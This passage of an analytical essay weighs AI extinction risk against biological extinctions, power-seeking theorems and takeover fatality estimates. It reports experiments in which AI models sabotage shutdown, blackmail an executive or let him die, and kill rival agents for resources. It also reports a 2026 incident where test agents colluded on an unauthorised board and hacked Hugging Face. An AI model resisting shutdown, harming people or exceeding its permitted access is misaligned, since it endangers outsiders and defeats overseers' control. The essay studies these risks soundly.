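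Suppose Europe had room for 100 bands. The descendants of each migrant band that settled would have about a 1 in 100 chance of eventually filling the continent. If 500 bands settled over the millennia, and their chances were independent, the probability that all of them failed would be less than 1 per cent. Kolodny and Feldman found their model consistent with about 12,000 years of coexistence, unless territories changed hands very rarely. The bands in the model compete for land as equals, so luck decides between them, as it does when neither side has an advantage in Lotka and Volterra's equations.

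Axel Timmermann came to a different conclusion in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). He simulated Neanderthals and modern humans in the rapidly changing climate of the ice age, and got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not explain the whole extinction. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann called the Neanderthals' disappearance "the first major extinction caused by our own species". However, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, a 2025 preprint that also simulated both species under a changing climate, found that the arrival of modern humans made extinction more likely even if they had no advantage. Whether modern humans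 had to be superior therefore seems to depend on how researchers build the model.

Another possibility is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) calculate in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans, followed by interbreeding, could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Modern humans would not have needed to be superior, and no Neanderthal would have had to die early. But absorption leaves descendants, many of whom are alive today, so it is a poor model for the death of every human.

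Physical evidence suggests that Neanderthals were already vulnerable. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA inherited through the mother from 59 individuals. Most of the late Neanderthals belonged to a single branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in south-western France, after the population had contracted. They were genetically very similar, and their numbers fell sharply before they disappeared. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated Neanderthal populations in Iberia using data on climate and archaeological sites. In the simulation, most Neanderthals lived in coastal refuges and were already declining when modern humans arrived.

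None of these models requires modern humans to have tried to wipe out the Neanderthals. *Living on the edge* concludes that violence between the two groups could explain only local losses, because Neanderthals were so thinly spread. If that is right, a thinking, tool-using kind of human died out without anyone pursuing its extinction. But today's human population is more than 100,000 times the highest of those estimates for Neanderthals, so the case is better evidence of what happens to a small remnant than of how a large population becomes that small.

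### Dinosaurs, mammals and plants

A successor may have had nothing to do with its predecessor's extinction. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for well over 100 million years without displacing them. After an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and all the dinosaurs except birds died out, mammals spread into the space the dinosaurs had left. Someone who compared only the world before and after might conclude that mammals had outcompeted the dinosaurs. Similarly, if machines ran the world after a nuclear war between people, they might have had no part in human extinction.

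Other extinctions had living causes that neither pursued their victims nor were obviously superior to them. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Many scientists think this contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues observe that many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. Freitas-Groff also mentions that cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, may have set off a global freeze, and that burrowing worms may have wiped out some of the earliest known animals.

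These cases count against the claim that some members of a species will always survive unless something pursues them. Over very large areas, the plants and microbes altered conditions that other species needed, and they had no contact with most of their victims. However, the changes took a very long time by human standards, and even the worst mass extinctions left many species alive.

### Eradication on purpose

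Smallpox is the clearest case of people pursuing an extinction and almost completing it. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, the last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Health workers looked for every remaining outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. This is what the pursuer view predicts, because the virus would probably have survived in some remote district if nobody had gone there to find it. But the virus is not quite extinct, because two laboratories still keep samples.

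The campaign worked by leaving the virus with no one to infect. If immunity had spread to everyone by accident, the virus would have died out in the same way. Intent mattered because it made the campaign more thorough than any known accidental process would have been.

Pursuit also often fails. Smallpox was eradicated partly because it had no animal host and its symptoms were easy to recognise. Many people carry polio without symptoms, and the campaign to eradicate it, which began in 1988, missed its target of finishing by 2000. Conservationists have cleared invasive mammals from many islands, but *A review of predator exclusion fencing* notes that this is impractical in some places, where they use fences and local control instead. The settlers' deliberate attacks on the locust also failed.

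### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff uses part of this record to estimate the risk from superhuman AI. He assembles a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and uses the frequency of bad outcomes among them as a starting estimate that he expects people to adjust. He gives most weight to the arrival of newly capable species and asks what share of other species they drove to extinction.

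| Case | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Megafauna genera, after people arrived | 67 per cent |
| Megafauna species, after people arrived | 50 per cent |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after people arrived | 34 per cent |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16 per cent |
| Megafauna species, averaged over eight great ape species | 6.25 per cent |
| Island birds, for each predatory mammal introduced | 0.6 per cent |
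| Megafauna species, averaged over 450 primate species | 0.1 per cent |
| Island birds, for each plant-eating mammal introduced | 0 per cent |

People are great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that has caused an extinction, so he divides 50 per cent by eight to estimate the average effect of a new great ape species. For primates, he divides by 450.

He also allows for speed. If AI changed the world no faster than a biological species does, the cases based on people would imply roughly no extinctions within fifty years. If the pace depended on the amount of computation, AI could do in fifty years what people did over their whole history. After weighting all the cases, he arrives at a range of 0 to 67 per cent for the first fifty years, with a mean of 6.69 per cent. (The detailed section of his document gives 8.24 per cent for the same period.)

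The choice of average matters more than that discrepancy. The 6.69 per cent is an ordinary weighted mean, which a few high figures can dominate. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean, calculated from odds, is 0.524 per cent, about 13 times lower. For example, the ordinary mean of 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent is about 25 per cent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 3 per cent.

Dividing by the number of apes or primates is hard to justify if the worry is about AI that can do what people do. Gorillas never developed spears or farming, so their harmless record is weak evidence about a newcomer with equivalent abilities. But megafauna were unusually vulnerable because they bred slowly and were worth hunting, and no megafauna species was nearly as numerous or widespread as people are today. I would therefore treat 6.69 per cent as only a midpoint between comparisons that all fit poorly.

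The estimates do not separate pursuit from indifference either. Freitas-Groff sets aside the differences between disease, predation and over-harvesting, reasoning that in each case a species expands "without regard to neighboring species". That description fits an indifferent AI well, but the gap between predatory and plant-eating mammals in his figures suggests that how a species expands matters a good deal. The starting estimate of extinction risk would be much lower for an AI that took resources as a grazing animal does than for one that killed people directly.

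For a reference class of threats such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, Freitas-Groff's mean chance of human extinction over fifty years is about 0.005 per cent, less than a thousandth of his figure for newly capable species. He thinks this class probably understates the risk from AI, because AI could have goals, and "killing every single human is difficult by accident". This is close to the pursuer view, though an AI can have goals without extinction being one of them.

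Combining all his reference classes, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six, with means from about 0.03 to 4 per cent. His means for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from about 16 to 26 per cent. In these comparisons, newcomers take a lot of resources from the species around them much more often than they drive those species extinct. He calls the exercise rough and warns against treating it as the final word.

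### A species that can see its own decline

None of the animals in this record could track the size of its own population. Neanderthals were intelligent, but they knew only a few neighbouring bands and would not have noticed a fall of half a per cent a year. Modern states hold censuses and register births and deaths, so they would detect a fall of that size within a few years. Extinction through a slow, unnoticed decline is plausible for mammoths but much less so for modern humans. A rapid change, such as heat from industry that doubles every year, would leave much less time between detection and disaster.

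People also learn faster than other animals. Island birds are easy prey partly because they evolved without mammalian predators, and they can take many generations to develop a fear of cats. People can recognise a new danger and warn the rest of the world within a day. If we judged by the losses on islands, we would therefore probably overestimate the danger to people from a predictable predator, but not necessarily the danger from an AI that also learns.

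In Lotka and Volterra's equations, the overlap between two populations is fixed. People could change it, for example by reserving farmland and water for themselves or by limiting how many machines anyone may build. In the table, reducing the places that each newcomer takes up from 1.0 to 0.4 changes the outcome from extinction to survival. But someone has to enforce the limit. Conservationists have saved several island bird species by removing rats and cats, which the birds could not have done themselves. The conservationists could do it because they had far more power than these predators. People who wanted to protect themselves from AI in this way would have to act while they still had power over it.

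People's ability to respond also exposes them to a danger that the animals did not face, because the possibility of resistance could give even an indifferent AI the precautionary motive that Soares describes. Great auks could not stop the feather trade, so the traders had no reason to kill them except for what their bodies were worth.

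## Do capable AI systems tend to take what people need?

An AI that never sought more resources than it had would not threaten anyone's farmland or climate, even if it was indifferent to human survival. The argument that indifference could be enough for extinction therefore depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Omohundro and Bostrom supported this idea mainly with examples. Other researchers have since tried to prove it mathematically, or have tested AI systems in situations where they could take resources, avoid shutdown or harm somebody to finish a task.

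### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied what an ideal agent that collects numerical rewards would do under every possible assignment of rewards.

A small example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it switches off for good. If it turns right, it enters a workshop, where it can spend the rest of its time sorting, painting or polishing. Suppose the four endings (off, sorting, painting and polishing) carry rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot always heads for the ending worth 4. That ending is "off" in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the robot turns right in the other 18. It turns right more often because three of the four endings lie that way, not because it has an urge to survive.

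| Activities in the workshop | Share of orders in which the robot avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 75 per cent |
| 9 | 90 per cent |
| 99 | 99 per cent |

The general proof works by pairing goals. In any order where "off" is best, swapping its reward with the reward for sorting makes sorting best, so the robot turns right. Every order that favours shutdown has a partner like this, so such orders can never be a majority. The remaining orders, in which painting or polishing is best, all favour turning right. Turner and colleagues proved that the same reasoning holds for any set of rewards, as long as one branch of the decision contains a copy of everything in the other. Their result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

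They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average if its rewards were unknown. If each ending has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent can expect 0.5 with only one ending available, 0.67 with two to choose from, and 0.75 with three. In this sense, the workshop gives the robot more power than the off switch does.

The video game Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops on a final screen, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to those situations therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

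All of this applies only if the agent cares about the future. A robot that cared only about whether its next step went left or right would have no general reason to prefer the workshop. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Omohundro's chess robot steals computers because its goal extends beyond the current game.

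The theorem also does not show that agents take resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why this would disempower anyone. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares includes resources, which an agent divides among the regions of its world, but it relies on specific rules for how resources used in one period produce those available in the next.

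One of Turner and colleagues' own examples suggests that keeping options open could protect people. They expect an agent moving through a room to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Human extinction is also irreversible, so an AI that valued its options would have some reason not to cause it. I don't think this is much protection, because an AI could keep the option open by preserving only a small colony of people, and it would have no use for the option once it had settled on a plan that did not involve them.

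### Are an AI's goals like random goals?

The proof counts every order of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some orders are more likely than others, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward. These differences in likelihood can reverse the result. If training made each of the 6 orders that favour shutdown a hundred times as likely as each of the other 18, the robot would accept shutdown about 97 per cent of the time, even though most of the possible orders would still favour avoiding it.

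In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) draws an analogy with his own choice between helping an old woman across the road and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from a random draw. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence with decent training data and an imperfect ability to learn about morality could be similarly reliable.

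A defender of the counting argument can reply that, as Soares argues, training doesn't fully determine an AI's goals. The defender would then count only the goals that fit the training equally well. That is a better argument than one about all possible goals, but nobody knows which goals these are or whether most of them are dangerous.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the endings. Suppose the robot's off state came in ten versions, each with a different coloured light. There would then be thirteen endings, ten of them off states, and the robot would accept shutdown in 77 per cent of cases. Thorstad makes this objection with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers could make AI safe by offering it. But a sensible agent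 might see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents do.

### Power without counting

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim and avoids this objection. He considers an agent whose goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and compares the sets of outcomes it could bring about from different positions.

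In the simplest case, one position offers every option that another does, plus others. An agent in the position with more options can never do worse, and for some goals it will do better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose that position. Survival roughly fits this description, because a running AI can either do nothing, like a switched-off AI, or do something else. This argument doesn't require counting outcomes, but it does assume that the AI doesn't care about being on or off for its own sake.

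A position can also be better for an agent whatever it wants, as when money or computing power improves its chances of success. Tarsney proves that a random agent will almost certainly choose such a position, and will take some risk to get it. Suppose an AI could expect a score of 0.5 from what it has now and 0.6 from having more power, but would score 0 if it tried to gain power and failed. It would try as long as the chance of failure was below one in six. Failure might mean that people fought back and switched the AI off.

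However, real choices nearly always involve giving something up. Tarsney shows that a random agent may then be no more likely to take the path with more options. In his example, one path leads to a lottery with a half chance of a first outcome, a third of a second and a sixth of a third. The other path offers a choice between two lotteries, which move either a sixth or a third of the probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent will take this path only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

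In many situations, nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the theory's predictions are better for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because absolute power would include every other option, so the agent would have no trade-offs to make. The theory is therefore a poor guide to an AI model that runs a company's accounts, and a better guide to the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But absolute power wouldn't determine whether an AI left people alone.

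### Gallow's random superintelligence

Gallow also assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence has random desires. He finds that such a superintelligence, facing a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, is equally likely to prefer either. It might want to calculate the digits of pi and not want to stop to repurpose the atoms in human bodies.

He finds three biases when the AI has more acts to choose from or the decision has several stages. The AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, if its desires follow a normal distribution. It tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. In many simple cases, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.

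To see why later choices matter, imagine the AI can have one of ten prizes, and each day it must either take that day's prize and stop, or wait. It will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine. If its desires are random, the chance of that is one in ten, so it will wait nine times out of ten.

But the option that gives an AI more choices can also be the more dangerous one for it. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can either stop and certainly survive, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than stopping, so an AI with random desires would probably play. Gallow also doubts that an AI would have more choices in a world without people, since agents force one another to make decisions.

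Gallow also cautions that a bias can make something more likely without making it likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. This is a good objection to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome". It is less reassuring about a superintelligence with random desires. By Gallow's proof, such an AI would choose any given act at least half the time if there were two, and at least one-eighth of the time if there were four. If one of the four killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least one in eight, which nobody would accept. His results are reassuring mainly if developers can give AI systems better desires than random ones, and he calls for empirical work on what these systems will actually want.

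*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer wants to achieve it, so it isn't neglecting the means to something it wants. If this is correct, an AI could accept retraining without being irrational, although Gallow's result suggests that many would still prefer to avoid it.

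In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one view, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable; on another, the act has to fit the goal in some way. Sharadin doubts that either view supports Bostrom's frightening conclusions. For example, an AI might already be 99.99 per cent sure of making its paperclips. If seizing a power station would raise that to 99.991 per cent, the seizure would promote the goal in the first sense, but most agents wouldn't bother for so small a gain.

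### How much would an AI take?

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many such agents would try to get it.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Very few people want to rule the world. States seek power, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state will not necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

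Even the last of Thorstad's claims does not imply extinction, because disempowered people may survive. An argument for extinction also needs the claim that the AI would take what the last people need to live, or kill them for some other reason.

How much an AI gains from those last resources depends on its goal. Suppose its score rises by one point whenever its resources double. Going from 1 to 2 per cent of the world's resources is then worth one point, while going from 99.9 to 100 per cent is worth only about 0.0014 points. If the AI valued the survivors' lives at more than that, it would leave them what they had. If its score instead rose in proportion to its resources, the last thousandth would be worth as much as any other. An AI that gave people no weight would take the last thousandth in either case, unless the effort outweighed the gain.

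Thorstad describes two ways in which an AI's goals could be bad enough for disaster. The AI might give far too little weight to people's disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals would differ from those people want it to have, but that alone would not make it dangerous. Turner and colleagues' theorem does not help show that dangerous goals are likely. Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown explains why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try.

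### Systems that do not press their aims everywhere

The theorems, like the Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, concern agents that optimise without limit. Grace argues that no physical system can do that, because the calculations would be impossibly long. She calls systems that push towards a goal without fully optimising for it, including people, "pseudo-agents". They range from a simple thermostat, to one that also opens the windows, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

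Grace imagines a household robot near the thermostat's end of the range, made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy for years without looking for a new way to make houses tidier. Similarly, an AI might run a supermarket chain as a person trying to make it profitable would, forecasting demand and planning strategy, without trying to control everyone who shops there.

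Omohundro expected an AI to remove its own circular preferences, but Grace replies that the attempt may fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the problem in how it ranks oranges and decides to value them exactly as much as pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, which is still circular. Grace suspects that such failures would be less common than successes, so her objection weakens Omohundro's argument but does not refute it.

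She also expects customers to avoid AI systems that pursue their goals by drastic means, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules. But she notes that some of the harm would fall on other people, whom customers have less reason to protect. Companies would therefore probably build systems that are more single-minded than is good for society. Selection among AI systems could also make single-minded ones more common, if they spread faster than others.

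### Experiments on simple and advanced systems

Experimenters have often seen AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests where trees were scarce. These very simple agents show that training can produce the wrong goal, but they had no concept of a person, so they could not be indifferent to people.

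Modern language models know a great deal about what people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the danger that a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with only this aim, and whether it would do the same. It said it would not, on moral grounds. Its answer is evidence that it understands what people value, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave, as Soares's chatbot example illustrates.

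Several experiments in 2025 tested what models did rather than what they said they would do. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami placed agents in a simulated world where they needed energy to survive. When energy was plentiful, the agents shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, agents based on several models killed others to take theirs, and the strongest models attacked more than 80 per cent of the time. This is close to the behaviour that instrumental convergence would predict, and the difference between plenty and scarcity matters for whether people can live alongside AI systems. However, the simulated world resembled a survival game, and the models had learned from human writing in which characters in such games usually fight, so the agents may have been imitating them.

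In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could continue, and in one case this happened in 97 per cent of runs. The rate varied a great deal with the wording of the instructions.

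Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had objected that the models in an early version of the test were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and might have misjudged which mattered more. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, the two OpenAI models they tested stopped resisting. In its fuller paper, Palisade still found some sabotage when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so ambiguity does not seem to explain all of the resistance. But the models were protecting a trivial task, and the experiment does not show that they valued their own survival or that they would have hurt anyone for it.

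Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested whether models would harm a person. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an imaginary firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models were willing to let the executive die. Telling the models not to endanger people made harmful behaviour less common but did not end it.

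Critics point out that the researchers had put the compromising emails where the model would see them and left it few other ways to succeed. A model may also have taken the scenario for fiction and played the part the story seemed to require. The results give only limited support to that explanation, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. If it had been acting out a story, it would probably have blackmailed more often when it stated that it was in a test, though a model's statements about its beliefs are not fully reliable.

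More capable models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are out of date. The experiments support a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which an assigned task can lead an AI to resist shutdown, take resources or harm someone even though nobody told it to. None of them let a model keep acquiring resources without limit, so none tested how much would have been enough for it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

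In July 2026 AI agents harmed a real organisation. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

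METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. The break-in was a means to an end, but the agents would have lost nothing if Hugging Face had somehow suffered no harm. By the test of what an agent would do about survivors, the harm was therefore a side effect.

This is better evidence than an example with an imaginary firm, because the victim was real and had no part in the test. It also shows that a very limited aim can be enough to make AI systems harm outsiders. The agents were trying to get information about a score, not to gather as much matter and energy as possible.

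The incident is weak evidence about extinction for much the same reason. Nobody died, and nothing in it required the agents to weigh human lives against their goal. They were taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was close to what they had been asked to do, although they had not been asked to break into this target. They also ran on computers that people maintained and could switch off. About 500 of the agents did not join in, which fits Grace's point that a system can have an aim without taking every opportunity to pursue it. METR had to infer the agents' motives partly from their reasoning and messages, which may not reveal everything that influenced them.

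The incident does count against the assumption that people will quickly notice harm done by their own AI systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

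## Would an indifferent process reach the last survivors?

Suppose that AI systems have already taken over and hold effectively all power against people's wishes. RAND's team found that known hazards would probably leave some people alive unless something went after them. Soares expects an AI in this position to kill everyone even if it does not care whether they live. Nobody could stop an AI that set out to hunt down the last survivors, but it is much less clear that they would die if the AI had no such aim.

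### The price of sparing people

In the comments on *But Why Would the AI Kill Us?*, Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from the time it saved by not keeping the Earth livable, which he guesses is closer to a month than a year.

Delay matters to an expanding AI because the universe is expanding too, and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. At that rate, Christiano's range covers delays of about two days to five years, so his figure does not depend on the delay being exactly a month.

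With so little at stake, a very weak preference could decide what happens to people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI might easily care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that it would, but not one as low as 10 per cent. A slight dislike of people would also outweigh the resources.

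Guarding people might not take much energy either. Soares had argued that killing people would be easier than watching them forever in case they built a rival. Another participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it. But he does not claim to be sure that people would be left with nothing. He writes that they might get a spare asteroid or a place in an alien zoo, and that he has not thought much about which because losing the rest of the universe matters more to him.

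Yudkowsky also argues, in *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), that an AI would need a reason to leave the Earth its sunlight, however little that is. He calculates that the Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can spare it. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI could easily keep people alive if it wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/150,000 of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

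Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore have no great quarrel about the price. They disagree about whether an AI would have any wish to pay it.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on this disagreement in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He describes the notes as low-effort work on a very speculative topic. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over and considers three ways this could lead to extinction.

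| Cause of extinction | Chance, given takeover | Would the AI be trying to kill people? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | No |
| The takeover itself | 5 per cent | Yes, to gain or keep power |
| A wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4 per cent | Usually, as a goal |
| All three | About 25 per cent | |

The takeover figure applies only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone, so the total is a little over 23 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds up. Nearly two-thirds of that risk comes from industrial expansion, which would kill people as a side effect. If he is right, looking only for AIs that want people dead would miss most of the risk.

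His definition of death is broader than the usual one because it includes altering people against their will so much that they become someone else, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. He considers that unlikely, but his 25 per cent might include some outcomes in which human bodies are still alive. He also counts only extinctions that the takeover causes within 300 years.

For industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough:

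0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, for which the AI would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. That lowers the chance of an insufficient motive from 20 to about 15 per cent:

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

This leaves a 28 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which he lowers to 25 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He puts the chance that expansion kills everyone at 15 per cent.

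Greenblatt does not explain how he gets from 25 to 15 per cent. But 15 per cent is also the probability he gives that the AI has no motive to spare people, and he believes that everyone would die in that case. If this is the connection, his estimate of extinction through expansion is just what remains after subtracting the 85 per cent chance that the AI has some motive to spare people.

Much depends on that number. One reader of the notes accepted the general argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The table applies Greenblatt's 15 per cent chance of an insufficient motive to three starting points and leaves out his small reduction for AIs that don't expand quickly.

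| Chance of a slight motive | No motive, so everyone dies | A motive, but not enough | People survive the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent (Greenblatt) | 15 per cent | 13 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 50 per cent (close to Christiano's lower limit) | 50 per cent | 7.5 per cent | 42.5 per cent |
| 12 per cent (the reader) | 88 per cent | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

Nobody knows how to measure the first column. All these figures are personal judgements, and Greenblatt's have changed several times. In a comment on Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later said it felt more like a third, adding "Shrug", and he suggested 20 per cent in an edit to his original comment. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, his estimate rose again. He put the chance that rapid expansion would kill more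 than half of humanity at about 35 per cent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent. He said much of the change came from being unsure what should count as extinction.

### How an AI could care and still not pay

Another reader objected that Greenblatt had confused caring slightly with spending a small share of one's resources. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his money on apples. An AI might likewise prefer that humanity live, all else being equal, and still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping humanity alive.

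Greenblatt replied that he had meant the kind of caring for which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources, however rich it became. He argued that people often care in this way, since most of them wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy. This answers the charge of confusion, but it makes his 85 per cent figure a much stronger claim than it first appears, because the AI has to be willing to give up something enormous in absolute terms for people who can offer it almost nothing.

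Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could have many reasons for behaving that way. They also argue that most slightly human-like preferences would not give people even a slightly good future.

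Perhaps 60 per cent of Greenblatt's confidence that an AI would have a slight motive to spare humans comes from trade, and 40 per cent from the AI's own concern for them. The trade could be with aliens that the AI expects to meet, or it could be a kind of deal between beings that never make contact, in which each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Either way, somebody elsewhere would have to want humans alive and have something to offer. A reader pointed out that some of these trading partners might prefer a stored copy of humanity to living people, in which case the AI could keep the copy and let the people die.

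In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated the two motives separately. He gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion on people, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI was interested in such deals and nobody paid more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and both provisos held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, because evidence that kindness is rare would count against both. The provisos may also fail, so the combined chance should be lower. His estimate also depends heavily on what beings nobody has observed would want.

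### Saving people would take work

An AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might not leave them where they are. Greenblatt thinks it might boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people in shelters. He estimates that rounding everybody up and housing them would delay the AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Sparing the Earth would delay it longer, but probably still by less than a year.

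On a planet that is becoming uninhabitable, the last survivors would die unless an AI looked for them and saved them. This contradicts the pursuer view's premise that survivors disappear only when something goes after them, which implies that an AI that ignores them is harmless to them.

Greenblatt describes three cases in which an AI with a slight motive would fail to do this work.

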